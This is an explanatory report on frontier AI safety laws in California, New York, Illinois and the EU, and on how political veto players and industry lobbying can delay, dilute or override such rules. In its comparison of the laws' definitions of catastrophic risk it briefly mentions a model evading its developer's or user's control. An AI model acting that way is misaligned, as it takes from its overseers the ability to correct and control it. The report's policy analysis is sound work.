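# Why binding frontier AI safety rules survive or weaken during implementation

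## What the binding rules require and how they can weaken

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess catastrophic risks, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents. California enacted the first such law in the United States on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union included comparable duties in its 2024 AI Act.

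A law of this kind can weaken after it is signed. Legislators can delay its start date or lower its fines, regulators can write loose implementing rules, a higher level of government can override it, and the official in charge can decline to enforce it.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to predict before training, so lawmakers use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. All three states set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion single calculations such as multiplications. This is the total for all training, including later fine-tuning, not a number of operations per second.

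The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, so it covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These counts are probably too low because developers rarely publish their training compute.

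Compute is a crude test of how dangerous a model is. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the state's current law, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones. To address this problem, the EU lets its AI Office designate models that fall below its compute threshold. California has a milder remedy, in which a state department reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes for the legislature to adopt or reject.

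Before these laws, governments relied on voluntary commitments. In May 2024, twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the larger developers published safety frameworks, documents on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities that could help a terrorist. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and that the public therefore needed mandatory, standardised reporting. New York's law contains nearly the same finding.

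The state laws largely make developers' earlier voluntary commitments binding. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and it faces a penalty for violating that framework. But the developer still chooses the risk thresholds and safeguards, and it may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These requirements are stronger than a voluntary commitment, which a company can drop without legal consequence, but much weaker than a safety standard set by the state.

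### The stages of a rule's life

A rule begins as a proposal, which sponsors amend as it moves through committees and chambers. It becomes law when everyone whose consent is legally required has approved it, which in an American state normally means both chambers and the governor. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

Somebody must then turn the statutes' phrases into detailed instructions, and the four laws assign that work differently. New York creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The EU's duties are broad, so a separate, voluntary Code of Practice lists the measures that would satisfy them. California leaves most of the content to each developer's own framework.

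Duties start to bind on their date of application. Enforcement can follow once an official has both a duty to enforce and the power to punish a breach, and these may start at different times. Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, the duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks, applied from 2 August 2025, while the power to fine their providers started a year later.

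Legislatures can amend a law at any point after enactment, even before it first applies. The clearest case is New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The rewritten text replaced almost all of the original.

### The main rules compared

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template, and their wording supports this. The state entries below come from the legislative texts: SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU's thresholds and duties come from CSIS, and its penalty and dates come from Articles 101 and 113 of the AI Act.

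| Rule | Who is covered | Core duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; summarise risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
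| New York State Senate: RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds | Framework, model reports and internal-use summaries as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General; a new state office for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois General Assembly: SB 315 | Same thresholds | California's duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; yearly independent audit; yearly disclosure statement | Attorney General; the state emergency agency for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
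| European Union: AI Act, GPAI models with systemic risk | Models at or above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office; no revenue threshold | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model; document it and keep a copyright policy | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

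Secondary sources disagree on several of these dates. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first passed, was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, which gives 19 March 2026, the date published by the law firm Alston & Bird. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, which matches neither the original nor the amended version. The correct date is 1 January 2027, which the amending statute substituted for the ninety-day clause. The bill tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, so on the dates alone the original text seems to have been in force for eight days. For California, CSIS gives January 2027, which is a year too late.

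The state laws target rare and very large harms. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury or falls under another heading. The EU's list of serious incidents extends to violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

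A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model must still publish a short report with each release, report critical incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it faces no matching fine for breaking these rules, because California's penalty clause, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large frontier developers, and the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit.

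The penalties also differ by orders of magnitude. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. This comparison somewhat understates the state penalties, since their caps apply per violation and a developer could commit several. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, and a court that counted each day or missing document separately could reach a much larger sum.

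### Four outcomes and how to observe them

Delay is the easiest outcome to observe because it can be measured by comparing two dates. A rule is delayed if it is applied or enforced later than the law first required or the proposal first planned. The RAISE Act was delayed by 288 days, from 19 March 2026 to 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents the later date as time for developers to assess their obligations and comply. The change counts as a delay whether or not that was a good reason.

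Dilution is a loss of scope, duties or penalties, either in the statute or in the detail written under it. Identifying it requires comparing two texts clause by clause. The amended RAISE text cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also drops a flat ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the amendment also added provisions, including the new office and the summaries of risk from internal use, and it lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50. Whether the Act as a whole became weaker therefore depends on how much weight one gives to each change, so it is safer to say which provisions became weaker.

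The parties will also disagree about whether such changes clarify the rules or weaken them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the first text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". By that account, the amendment clarified the law. Clarifying a duty can improve it, but cutting the fine from $10 million to $1 million reduces the penalty whatever the motive.

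Whether a rule has weakened also depends on the baseline. SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, but it has lost nothing since the California legislature passed it. Sponsors often put demands in first drafts that they expect to trade away, so a cut from a first draft is weaker evidence of successful opposition than a cut from a text that a legislature has already passed.

Override occurs when another law or a court stops a rule from applying even though its text has not changed. SB 53, for example, overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. When federal law overrides state law, this is called preemption, and SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an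 executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Such an attempt is not an override, because the state laws remain in force until a court or Congress acts.

A state's choice to defer to federal rules also does not count as weakening. California may accept a developer's compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of compliance with its own. Illinois has a similar clause, but the federal rule must also require independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

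Enforcement means that a public authority uses its powers against a suspected or proven breach by opening an investigation, suing, or obtaining a penalty or an order. For example, California's Attorney General would be enforcing the rules by suing a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. A developer that publishes its framework on time is complying, perhaps partly because of the threat of a fine. A lack of lawsuits could therefore mean that every company obeys, that officials cannot see the breaches, or that they see them and do nothing. Only evidence of a breach that drew no response distinguishes the last case from the others.

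A rule can apply on schedule and still lose provisions or go unenforced, because different people control these outcomes. SB 53 applied on schedule, but CSIS recounts that a duty to retain an independent evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 and removed before the final text. A strict rule can also go unenforced, because legislators decide what a developer must do while an attorney general decides whether to spend staff and money on a case. A lack of information can hinder enforcement as much as a lack of will. Illinois has the strictest audit duty of the three states, and its Attorney General can request the auditor's report, but the developer may first redact trade secrets and security details. The audit's usefulness to an enforcer will therefore depend partly on how much companies redact.

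Firms, associations and governments that oppose a rule can press for changes at any of these points. The question is whether their number or their cohesion, meaning how far they ask for the same change, does more to weaken the rule. A large coalition has more money and contacts, but its members may want incompatible things, such as a later date, an exemption for open models or a single federal law. Three companies that all want the same clause deleted might be more successful at weakening the rule.

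CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those closest to existing industry practice became law. This pattern is equally consistent with a large opposition and a united one, so it cannot show which explains the outcome. It is also consistent with legislators having judged the less demanding bills to be better policy.

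## Veto players: why an enacted rule is hard to repeal but can still be diluted

Companies that oppose a frontier AI rule cannot change it themselves, however many they are. Only the bodies with formal power over the law can do that, and usually several of them must agree. Political scientists call these bodies veto players. Veto player theory explains fairly precisely why opponents who fail to stop a bill struggle to get the law repealed, but may still get much of what they wanted from the agency that applies it.

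### Who counts as a veto player

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed veto player theory in the 1990s to compare countries with very different institutions. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines veto players as the individual or collective actors who must agree before the legislative status quo can change. Constitutions create institutional veto players, such as the president, the House and the Senate in the United States. Partisan veto players arise from current party politics. In a coalition government, for example, each governing party can usually block a bill that its partners want. In the European Union, a law needs the agreement of the Council of Ministers (where national governments vote), the European Parliament and, usually, the European Commission.

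To count veto players, Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, starts with the institutions. If the same parties always make up a chamber's majority, he replaces the chamber with those parties. He then drops any player whose position lies between those of the others (the example below shows why). A constitutional court that can strike down laws is also a veto player, but a court that only interprets a statute is not, since the legislature can respond by passing a new one.

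The number of veto players also depends on the legal route. When French President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign its government's ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A US president can issue an executive order alone, so a successor can revoke it alone, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI.

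Companies and trade associations are not veto players, because nobody needs their consent to pass, amend or repeal a law. Other fields have exceptions. In Scandinavia, for example, national associations of employers and workers bargain over pay alongside the government, and Tsebelis treats this as a deliberate way to add veto players in one policy area. The frontier AI laws give developers no such role. A company that opposes them can affect the outcome only by influencing a veto player, for example by persuading a governor that a bill is too strict.

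### A worked example

Suppose safety rules are scored for strictness from 0 (no rule) to 10 (the strictest imaginable). The lower chamber of a legislature wants a 4, the upper chamber wants a 6 and the governor wants an 8. No rule exists yet, so the status quo is 0. Each player prefers whichever of two options is closer to its own position.

The lower chamber will accept anything between 0 and 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is. The upper chamber will accept anything up to 12 and the governor anything up to 16, which covers the whole scale. The winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo, therefore runs from 0 to 8.

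Where the new rule falls within the winset depends on who makes the final offer, whom Tsebelis calls the agenda setter. If the governor could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, he or she would propose a rule just under 8, while the lower chamber would propose 4. In presidential systems the legislature usually has this advantage, since the executive can only sign or veto what it receives. Suppose the two chambers split the difference and pass a rule at 5, and the governor signs it.

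Opponents now want to repeal the rule, but a return to 0 would leave all three players further from what they want. Smaller changes would also fail, because the upper chamber and the governor would refuse a cut to 4.5 and the lower chamber would refuse an increase to 5.5. The rule lies in the core, the set of policies from which any move would make at least one veto player worse off. The core here runs from 4 to 8.

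The head of the agency that must apply the rule would prefer a strictness of 1. If she applies it at 4, the upper chamber and the governor will object, but they can't pass a correction without the lower chamber, which has exactly what it wants. If she goes down to 3, all three players would prefer anything between 3 and 5, so they can agree to overrule her. Four is therefore the lowest level she can safely choose. Companies then face a rule of 4, although the statute still sets it at 5.

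Suppose the constitution also requires the consent of a fourth player, who wants a strictness of 1. If the status quo is 0, this player rejects anything above 2, so a new rule can be no stricter than 2. A rule already enacted at 5 is still safe from repeal because the original three players still oppose repealing it. But the agency can now apply the rule at 1, since the fourth player will block any correction.

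| | Players at 4, 6 and 8 | Players at 1, 4, 6 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| New rules that can replace a status quo of 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 2 |
| Core | 4 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Can the players repeal a rule enacted at 5? | No | No |
| Lowest level at which the agency can safely apply that rule | 4 | 1 |

The extra player makes a strict rule much harder to pass but doesn't make an existing one any easier to repeal. It also lets the agency weaken the rule in practice, from a strictness of 4 to 1.

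By the same arithmetic, opponents lobbying before enactment should concentrate on the player closest to the status quo. Moving the lower chamber from 4 to 2 would lower the strictest possible rule from 8 to 4, while moving the governor from 8 to 6 would not change the winset. After enactment, repeal requires all three players to prefer 0 to 5, so each must be below 2.5. Weakening the rule in practice is much easier, because the agency can apply it at 2 if opponents move just the lower chamber to 2.

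The number of companies does not enter this calculation. Companies affect the result only by changing a veto player's position, so a coalition of fifty firms may achieve nothing, while a single firm that influences a governor could halve the strictest rule that can pass. Large or united coalitions may well be better at moving veto players, but the theory does not cover that question, which concerns lobbying and collective action.

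### Number, distance and cohesion

The upper chamber, at 6, makes no difference in the example. Without it, the winset would still run from 0 to 8 and the core from 4 to 8, because any change that suits the players at both 4 and 8 also suits everyone between them. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Counting vetoes can therefore be misleading, since ten veto players who all want the same thing can change a law as easily as one can, but two who are far apart may be unable to change anything.

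Adding a veto player can only make policy more stable or leave its stability unchanged. The effect depends on whether the new player's position is outside the range of the existing players, and on which side. For instance, a fourth player at 9 would extend the core to 9 but leave the winset from 0 unchanged, because the lower chamber at 4 would still be the limiting vote.

Stability also reduces the agenda setter's advantage. With players at 4, 6 and 8, a new rule could range from 4 to almost 8, depending on who makes the offer. Once a player at 1 also has a veto, the rule can range only from 1 to just under 2.

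The effect of internal cohesion, meaning how close the policy positions of a collective veto player's members are, depends on the voting rule. Tsebelis (1995) argued in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that cohesive veto players reduce the potential for policy change. That holds for bodies that decide by simple majority, but his 2000 article shows that cohesion has the opposite effect in bodies that need a qualified majority, such as two thirds.

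Under simple majority rule, a divided chamber can form many majorities. Suppose three equal factions disagree about both how strict audits should be and when the law should start, and no faction's position is a straight compromise between the other two. Whatever the current law is, some pair of factions can find a change that both prefer. If all three wanted the same law and already had it, no majority would want to change it.

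Tsebelis expresses this as an outer limit on how far policy can move. On a map of members' positions on two policy issues, a median line is any line with no more than half of the members on either side. The "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is *r* and the status quo lies at a distance *d* from its centre, then every policy that a majority prefers to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. More scattered members usually mean a larger *r*, which widens the limit but does not guarantee that a majority will agree on anything. The radius also tends to shrink as the number of members grows, so the effect is probably small in a chamber of several hundred. On a single issue with an odd number of members, the effect disappears because the median member decides.

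A qualified majority gives dissenters more power. Consider a five-member body that needs four votes to leave a status quo of 0. If its members stand at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the fourth vote must come from the member at 5, who accepts anything up to 10. If they stand at 1, 3, 6, 9 and 10, the median is still 6, but the fourth vote must come from the member at 3, who accepts nothing above 6. The more scattered body can change less because it needs votes from members further from its centre.

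Several of the bodies that could change AI rules need more than a simple majority, officially or in effect. Most significant bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end a filibuster, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto. The EU's Council of Ministers votes by qualified majority on much of its legislation. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members for some amendments, so if a quarter of the members are absent, an amendment needs two thirds of those present. Divisions inside the US Senate should therefore make it harder to pass a federal law that overrides state AI rules, while divisions inside a state chamber that votes by simple majority might make its AI law slightly easier to amend.

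A veto player's cohesion is also different from that of the companies that oppose a rule. For example, a legislature could be badly split over a bill that every large developer wants to change in the same way.

### Why agencies and courts gain room

Tsebelis applies the same logic to courts and government agencies. A court can interpret a statute in any way that falls inside the core without fear that the legislature will overrule it. He uses this to explain why the US Supreme Court, rather than Congress, made some of the largest changes in postwar American policy, including school desegregation. In the EU, the European Court of Justice pushed integration forward through its rulings from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, when member states needed unanimity to legislate. Its role declined after qualified majority voting made legislation easier.

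An agency that wants to be strict has the same discretion. In the three-player example, an agency head who preferred 10 could apply the enacted 5 at a strictness of 8, because the governor would block any correction. The theory therefore predicts that agencies have wide discretion when there are many veto players. Whether that discretion weakens a rule depends on who runs the agency and who influences them, so the rule's opponents have as much reason to care about appointments to the agency as about amendments to the rule.

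Statutory wording narrows this freedom in practice. In the example, the agency can treat a rule of 5 as a 4 or an 8, but a company or an attorney general could ask a court to hold it to the text. An agency has almost no room to interpret a fine of $1 million or a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it would have a lot of room to interpret a duty to manage risk "appropriately". However, passing a correction takes legislative time, so an agency could drift slightly beyond the core before anyone bothers to respond.

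Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell have argued that agencies have less freedom in systems with many veto players. They took the United States and the United Kingdom as their models of presidential and parliamentary government, and claimed that presidential systems produce extremely detailed laws and procedures to constrain officials. Tsebelis replies that the two views are compatible. A single governing party can instruct its officials directly, so it has little need for detailed statutes. Several veto players will try to write their bargain into the statute, but they can do so only where they agree on the details. Where they disagree, they write something general and leave officials to settle it.

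If Tsebelis is right, a frontier AI law is most exposed to dilution where its drafters used vague words to avoid settling a disagreement. Numbers, dates and definitions in the disputed duties would therefore be a better sign than the law's length that it will resist dilution.

### What happens if nobody acts

The example assumed that an enacted rule stays in force while the veto players disagree. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis says in a footnote that "winset of the default outcome" would be more accurate than "winset of the status quo", but he keeps the familiar term because the default outcome is usually the status quo. In a study of eighteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991, Herbert Döring found that parliaments put 73% of 541 bills to a final vote against the status quo.

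The effect of blocking a budget depends on what happens to funding when no budget passes. Some countries reuse last year's figures, so a veto player who blocks the budget there leaves a safety agency with the same money as before. If the agency's funding instead lapses without a new vote, blocking the budget leaves it with nothing.

Some safety duties are self-executing, meaning they bind on a fixed date without further government action. California's duty to publish a safety framework is close to this type because each developer writes its own framework. To remove the duty, opponents need a new law, which requires the consent of every veto player.

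Other duties have no practical effect until somebody adopts a technical standard, publishes guidance or provides a budget. Until then, the strictness in practice is 0, even if the statute requires 5. Suppose all four players in the example must consent to the standard, guidance or budget. The player at 1 will accept nothing above 2. This player could not repeal the rule at 5, but can now hold it at 2 or below without changing the statute.

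In practice, standards and guidance usually need approval from an agency or an expert committee, and rarely from a whole legislature. It therefore matters who sits on that body, whether it decides by consensus, and whether the duty takes effect even if the body misses its deadline. Letting the duty take effect anyway removes the incentive to stall, but developers may then have to comply before anyone has told them what compliance involves, which gives them a reasonable argument for delay.

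A rule's start date is also harder to postpone when the statute fixes it, because every veto player must agree to the change, whereas opponents of a date set by an agency need to persuade only the agency.

### The arithmetic of repeated approvals

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky offered a simpler and more pessimistic model in their 1973 book on a federal programme in Oakland, California. In a reviewer's summary, quoted on Contemporary Thinkers' web page *Implementation*, every programme has several decision points, someone must give clearance at each one, and the chance of success falls sharply as the clearances multiply.

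If a programme requires *n* independent steps, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all succeed is *p*ⁿ. With 70 steps, that probability is about 0.49 if each step has a 99% chance of success, and about 0.03 if each has a 95% chance. So a programme can fail even though almost everyone involved is willing to approve it.

Under the formula, a short chain of approvals has much better odds. A safety duty that needs seven approvals, each with a 95% chance, would receive all of them about 70% of the time. This suggests that one way to protect a rule is to write it so that fewer people have to approve anything after enactment.

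Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that approvals are rarely independent and that a refusal is rarely final. If supporters get a second independent attempt at each of the 70 steps, with the same 95% chance of success, their chance of passing a given step rises to 99.75%, and their chance of passing all 70 rises from 3% to about 84%. Supporters can also seek early approvals that make later ones more likely, or bundle several approvals into one decision. If seven offices each granted or refused ten of the 70 approvals as a group, the chance of success would be about 70%.

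Bowen also advised officials to reduce the policy itself, which makes approval easier because there is less to object to. This may be sensible for an official who wants a programme to survive, but it dilutes the policy, so a high survival rate could hide a large loss of content.

In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) tested the original model's sensitivity and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and computations. He also found no empirical basis for the probabilities. That seems right, and neither 0.49 nor 0.03 works as a forecast for any real law. The calculation still shows how small risks accumulate when every step is essential and nobody can retry.

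In the approvals model, each extra approval step lowers the chance of success, whereas in Tsebelis's theory an extra approver whose position lies between those of the others changes nothing. Tsebelis's theory is more convincing for major political decisions, where approvers know what they want. The approvals model may be better for routine administration, where files get lost, posts stay vacant and consultations overrun without anyone intending to block the rule.

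The formula also applies to attempts to weaken a rule. A repeal that needs four approvals, each with an even chance, succeeds about 6% of the time. Long chains of approval favor the default outcome. They help keep a self-executing duty in force, but when a duty can't apply until a standard is adopted, they also make adoption less likely.

### How well the theory has done in tests

Tsebelis summarises the tests researchers had carried out by 2000. His own test covers labour legislation in sixteen European countries. He identified the significant bills and measured the ideological distance between the veto players, including coalition parties, presidents with vetoes and upper chambers under different control. Countries whose veto players were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws. The relationship remained after he controlled for how long each government lasted and how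 far it differed ideologically from the one before.

Kathleen Bawn examined German federal spending, with the previous year's allocation as the default. She sorted budget items by whether the Social Democrats or the Christian Democrats favoured them. Spending on the Social Democrats' items rose significantly when the party joined the government in 1966. It stayed constant in 1969, even though the party had become the senior partner in a new coalition with the Free Democrats, who on Bawn's account wanted to restrain spending. This fits the idea that one reluctant veto player can cancel another's gain in power.

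Budget deficits and inflation provide a sharper test because rival theories predict different outcomes. Tsebelis expects many veto players to preserve whatever a country was already doing. Several economists had argued instead that many veto players cause deficits, since each one protects its own spending and nobody takes responsibility for the total. Robert Franzese found that among advanced economies with many veto players, high-debt Italy kept running high deficits, while low-debt Switzerland kept its deficits low. Countries with single-party governments could move away from their earlier pattern. Daniel Treisman found something similar in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s, where federal systems seemed to keep inflation low in rich countries and high in developing ones.

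These results support the claim that many veto players make policy stable, which implies that an enacted AI law would be hard to repeal. The evidence that veto players also increase discretion is thinner. Nicos Alivizatos found that judges were most active in countries with many veto players. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank became more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows whether an agency weakened a safety rule under industry pressure.

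Some evidence fits veto player theory poorly. David Mayhew compared periods when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency with periods of divided control, and found no significant difference in the number of important laws. Tsebelis, drawing on work by David Jones, attributes this to the filibuster, which means important bills need votes from both parties whoever controls the presidency. This explanation is plausible and follows from his treatment of qualified majorities, but it came after the finding, so it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would.

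*Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) reviews case studies with equally mixed results. Giuliano Bonoli found that European governments with multiple veto points still passed pension reforms, but had to make more concessions. The recent history of state AI laws looks a lot like this. Joel Hellman, who studied economic reform in post-communist countries, argued that having more parties in government was associated with more policy change, the opposite of what simply counting veto players would predict.

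### The main objections

Ganghof doubts that researchers identify veto players consistently. Published indices include two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so a researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that correlates with the result of interest. Case studies have the same weakness. The British government is usually treated as a single veto player, but when it made concessions on pensions, Bonoli divided the executive into several players, which allowed the theory to explain the concessions.

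California shows how the way veto players are counted can change the prediction. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though his own party, the Democrats, controlled both chambers. Under Tsebelis's rules, institutions all held by one disciplined party count as a single veto player, so a bill that the legislature passes should become law. The veto is still consistent with his theory, because he treats American parties as too loosely organised to merge their institutions into one player. But an analyst has to decide whether to count the institutions separately before looking at the result.

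Measuring preferences is harder still. Newsom's veto shows that he preferred the existing position to SB 1047. But using the veto to place him at 2 on the strictness scale, and then using that placement to explain the veto, is circular. An analyst needs separate evidence, such as statements Newsom made before the bill reached him, but politicians often keep their statements vague for as long as they can.

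Tsebelis's geometry also assumes that players give every issue equal weight and make no side payments, meaning that they don't trade a vote on one subject for a favour on another. New York's RAISE Act fits the second assumption poorly. Hochul could demand changes before signing because the alternative to agreement was no law. Once she had signed, the stricter original text would stand unless legislators agreed to amend it, so those who preferred it could have refused. They still passed the weaker amendment, most likely because they expected to need her signature on other bills and could not risk breaking a promise. A model of repeated bargaining could include this, but the basic version treats each decision in isolation.

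Finally, the theory treats preferences as fixed. Ganghof notes that some such assumption is unavoidable, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a player accepted a policy because it lacked power or because it had changed its mind. But preferences about frontier AI may change quickly. A serious security incident could move a governor from 4 to 8 within a week, and a threat by large employers to leave the state could move her back. Tsebelis's method shows the consequences of each move once it has happened, but it does not explain why some groups of companies succeed in changing a governor's position and others fail.

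## When the number and unity of opponents matter: theory and evidence from other regulation

Companies that want a safety rule weakened have to spend money persuading the people who hold vetoes, and competitors that spend nothing share the benefit. Research on the political economy of regulation starts from this problem and reaches conflicting conclusions about whether a larger number of opponents is more effective. A small group of firms is easier to organise, but a large group employs more people in more places, which politicians care about.

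### Why five firms lobby and a thousand may not

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational people in a large group usually won't act on a common interest, although many social scientists before the 1960s assumed that people would. A weaker regulation is a collective good, meaning that every affected firm benefits whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying.

Suppose weakening an audit duty would be worth $100 million to an industry, and lobbying for the change would cost $10 million. The table shows how a firm's incentive to pay for the lobbying depends on the number of firms in the industry.

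| Equal firms in the industry | Gain to each firm | Would one firm pay the full cost? | Fewest firms that could split the cost and still profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 million | Yes | 1 |
| 20 | $5 million | No | 3 |
| 1,000 | $0.1 million | No | 101 |

If all 1,000 firms split the cost, each would pay $10,000 for a gain of $100,000. But a firm that keeps its $10,000 loses nothing, because one contribution in a thousand won't decide the result. If every firm reasons this way, none of them lobbies.

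Olson calls the five firms a "privileged" group, the twenty an "intermediate" group and the thousand a "latent" group. Even the five could fail to lobby if each held out, hoping another would pay, though Olson doubted they would keep making this mistake for long. The outcome also depends on the firms having equal shares. If one of the thousand had 30% of the industry's sales, it would gain $30 million and pay for the lobbying itself.

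Latent groups can still organise if an association offers something that non-members can't get. Olson's main example is the American Medical Association, which attracted doctors with journals and help against malpractice suits. It then used its large membership to lobby. In the example above, an association might sell each firm $60,000 worth of research and advice for a $50,000 fee. If the service costs $30,000 per firm to provide, 1,000 members would leave a surplus of $20 million, twice the lobbying budget.

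Olson used this argument to explain why single American industries won tariffs and tax loopholes while business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. Most trade associations were small. In metal products, 153 of 421 had fewer than 20 members. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for all industry, got about half its money from about 5% of its members. By this logic, a handful of frontier developers with a shared complaint should be easier to mobilise than the technology industry as a whole.

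The people whom a safety rule protects are a latent group too. If weakening the audit duty did $200 million of harm, spread over 10 million people, each would lose $20, and hardly anyone would study an audit clause to save $20. But a few rich donors who care about catastrophic risk could fund the campaign for the rule by themselves. Olson thought his theory was not especially useful for philanthropic groups, which include some of the organisations that campaign for AI safety rules. *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* (Congleton, 2015) adds that politics, technology and culture also affect which groups organise. Communication is far cheaper than it was in 1965, so the disadvantage of large groups has probably shrunk.

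### What politicians get in return

Olson explains which groups will lobby, but politicians still decide whether to give them anything. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated this as a market in which politicians supply regulation to industries in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions. His best-known claim is that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He had in mind limits on new competitors, controls on substitute products, and state-enforced price-fixing. Scholars now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase in it.

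Stigler's famous claim fits frontier safety duties poorly, because these duties mostly add costs and keep nobody out of the market. His remarks about opponents are more relevant. He expected the people harmed by a proposal to "weaken, delay, or prevent" it when they could act together cheaply. He also suggested that more concentrated industries could spend more on legislation, but called this a conjecture because economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour.

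Stigler tested his theory on the licensing of eleven occupations by American states. Licences keep out competitors, so he expected politically stronger occupations to get them earlier. He measured strength by the occupation's share of the labour force and by the share of its members who lived in large cities, where organising would be easier. When he pooled the occupations, those concentrated in cities got licences significantly earlier, while size had no significant effect. This is some evidence that ease of organisation matters more than numbers, but not strong evidence, because more than half of the coefficients for individual occupations were insignificant, and city dwellers may have had more use for licensing.

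His other test concerned truck weight limits in the early 1930s, which railways favoured because trucks were taking their business. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks competed with them less), and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks among the 48 states. Farmers needed trucks even though they were not in the haulage business, and they had votes in places where hauliers had few.

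Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, argued that a politician who wants to stay in office balances the industry's support against everyone else's, and so will rarely give either side all it wants. This suggests that politicians would partly weaken an audit duty rather than remove it. Halving a fine may lose them few votes because few voters will notice, whereas repealing the whole law would lose them many more.

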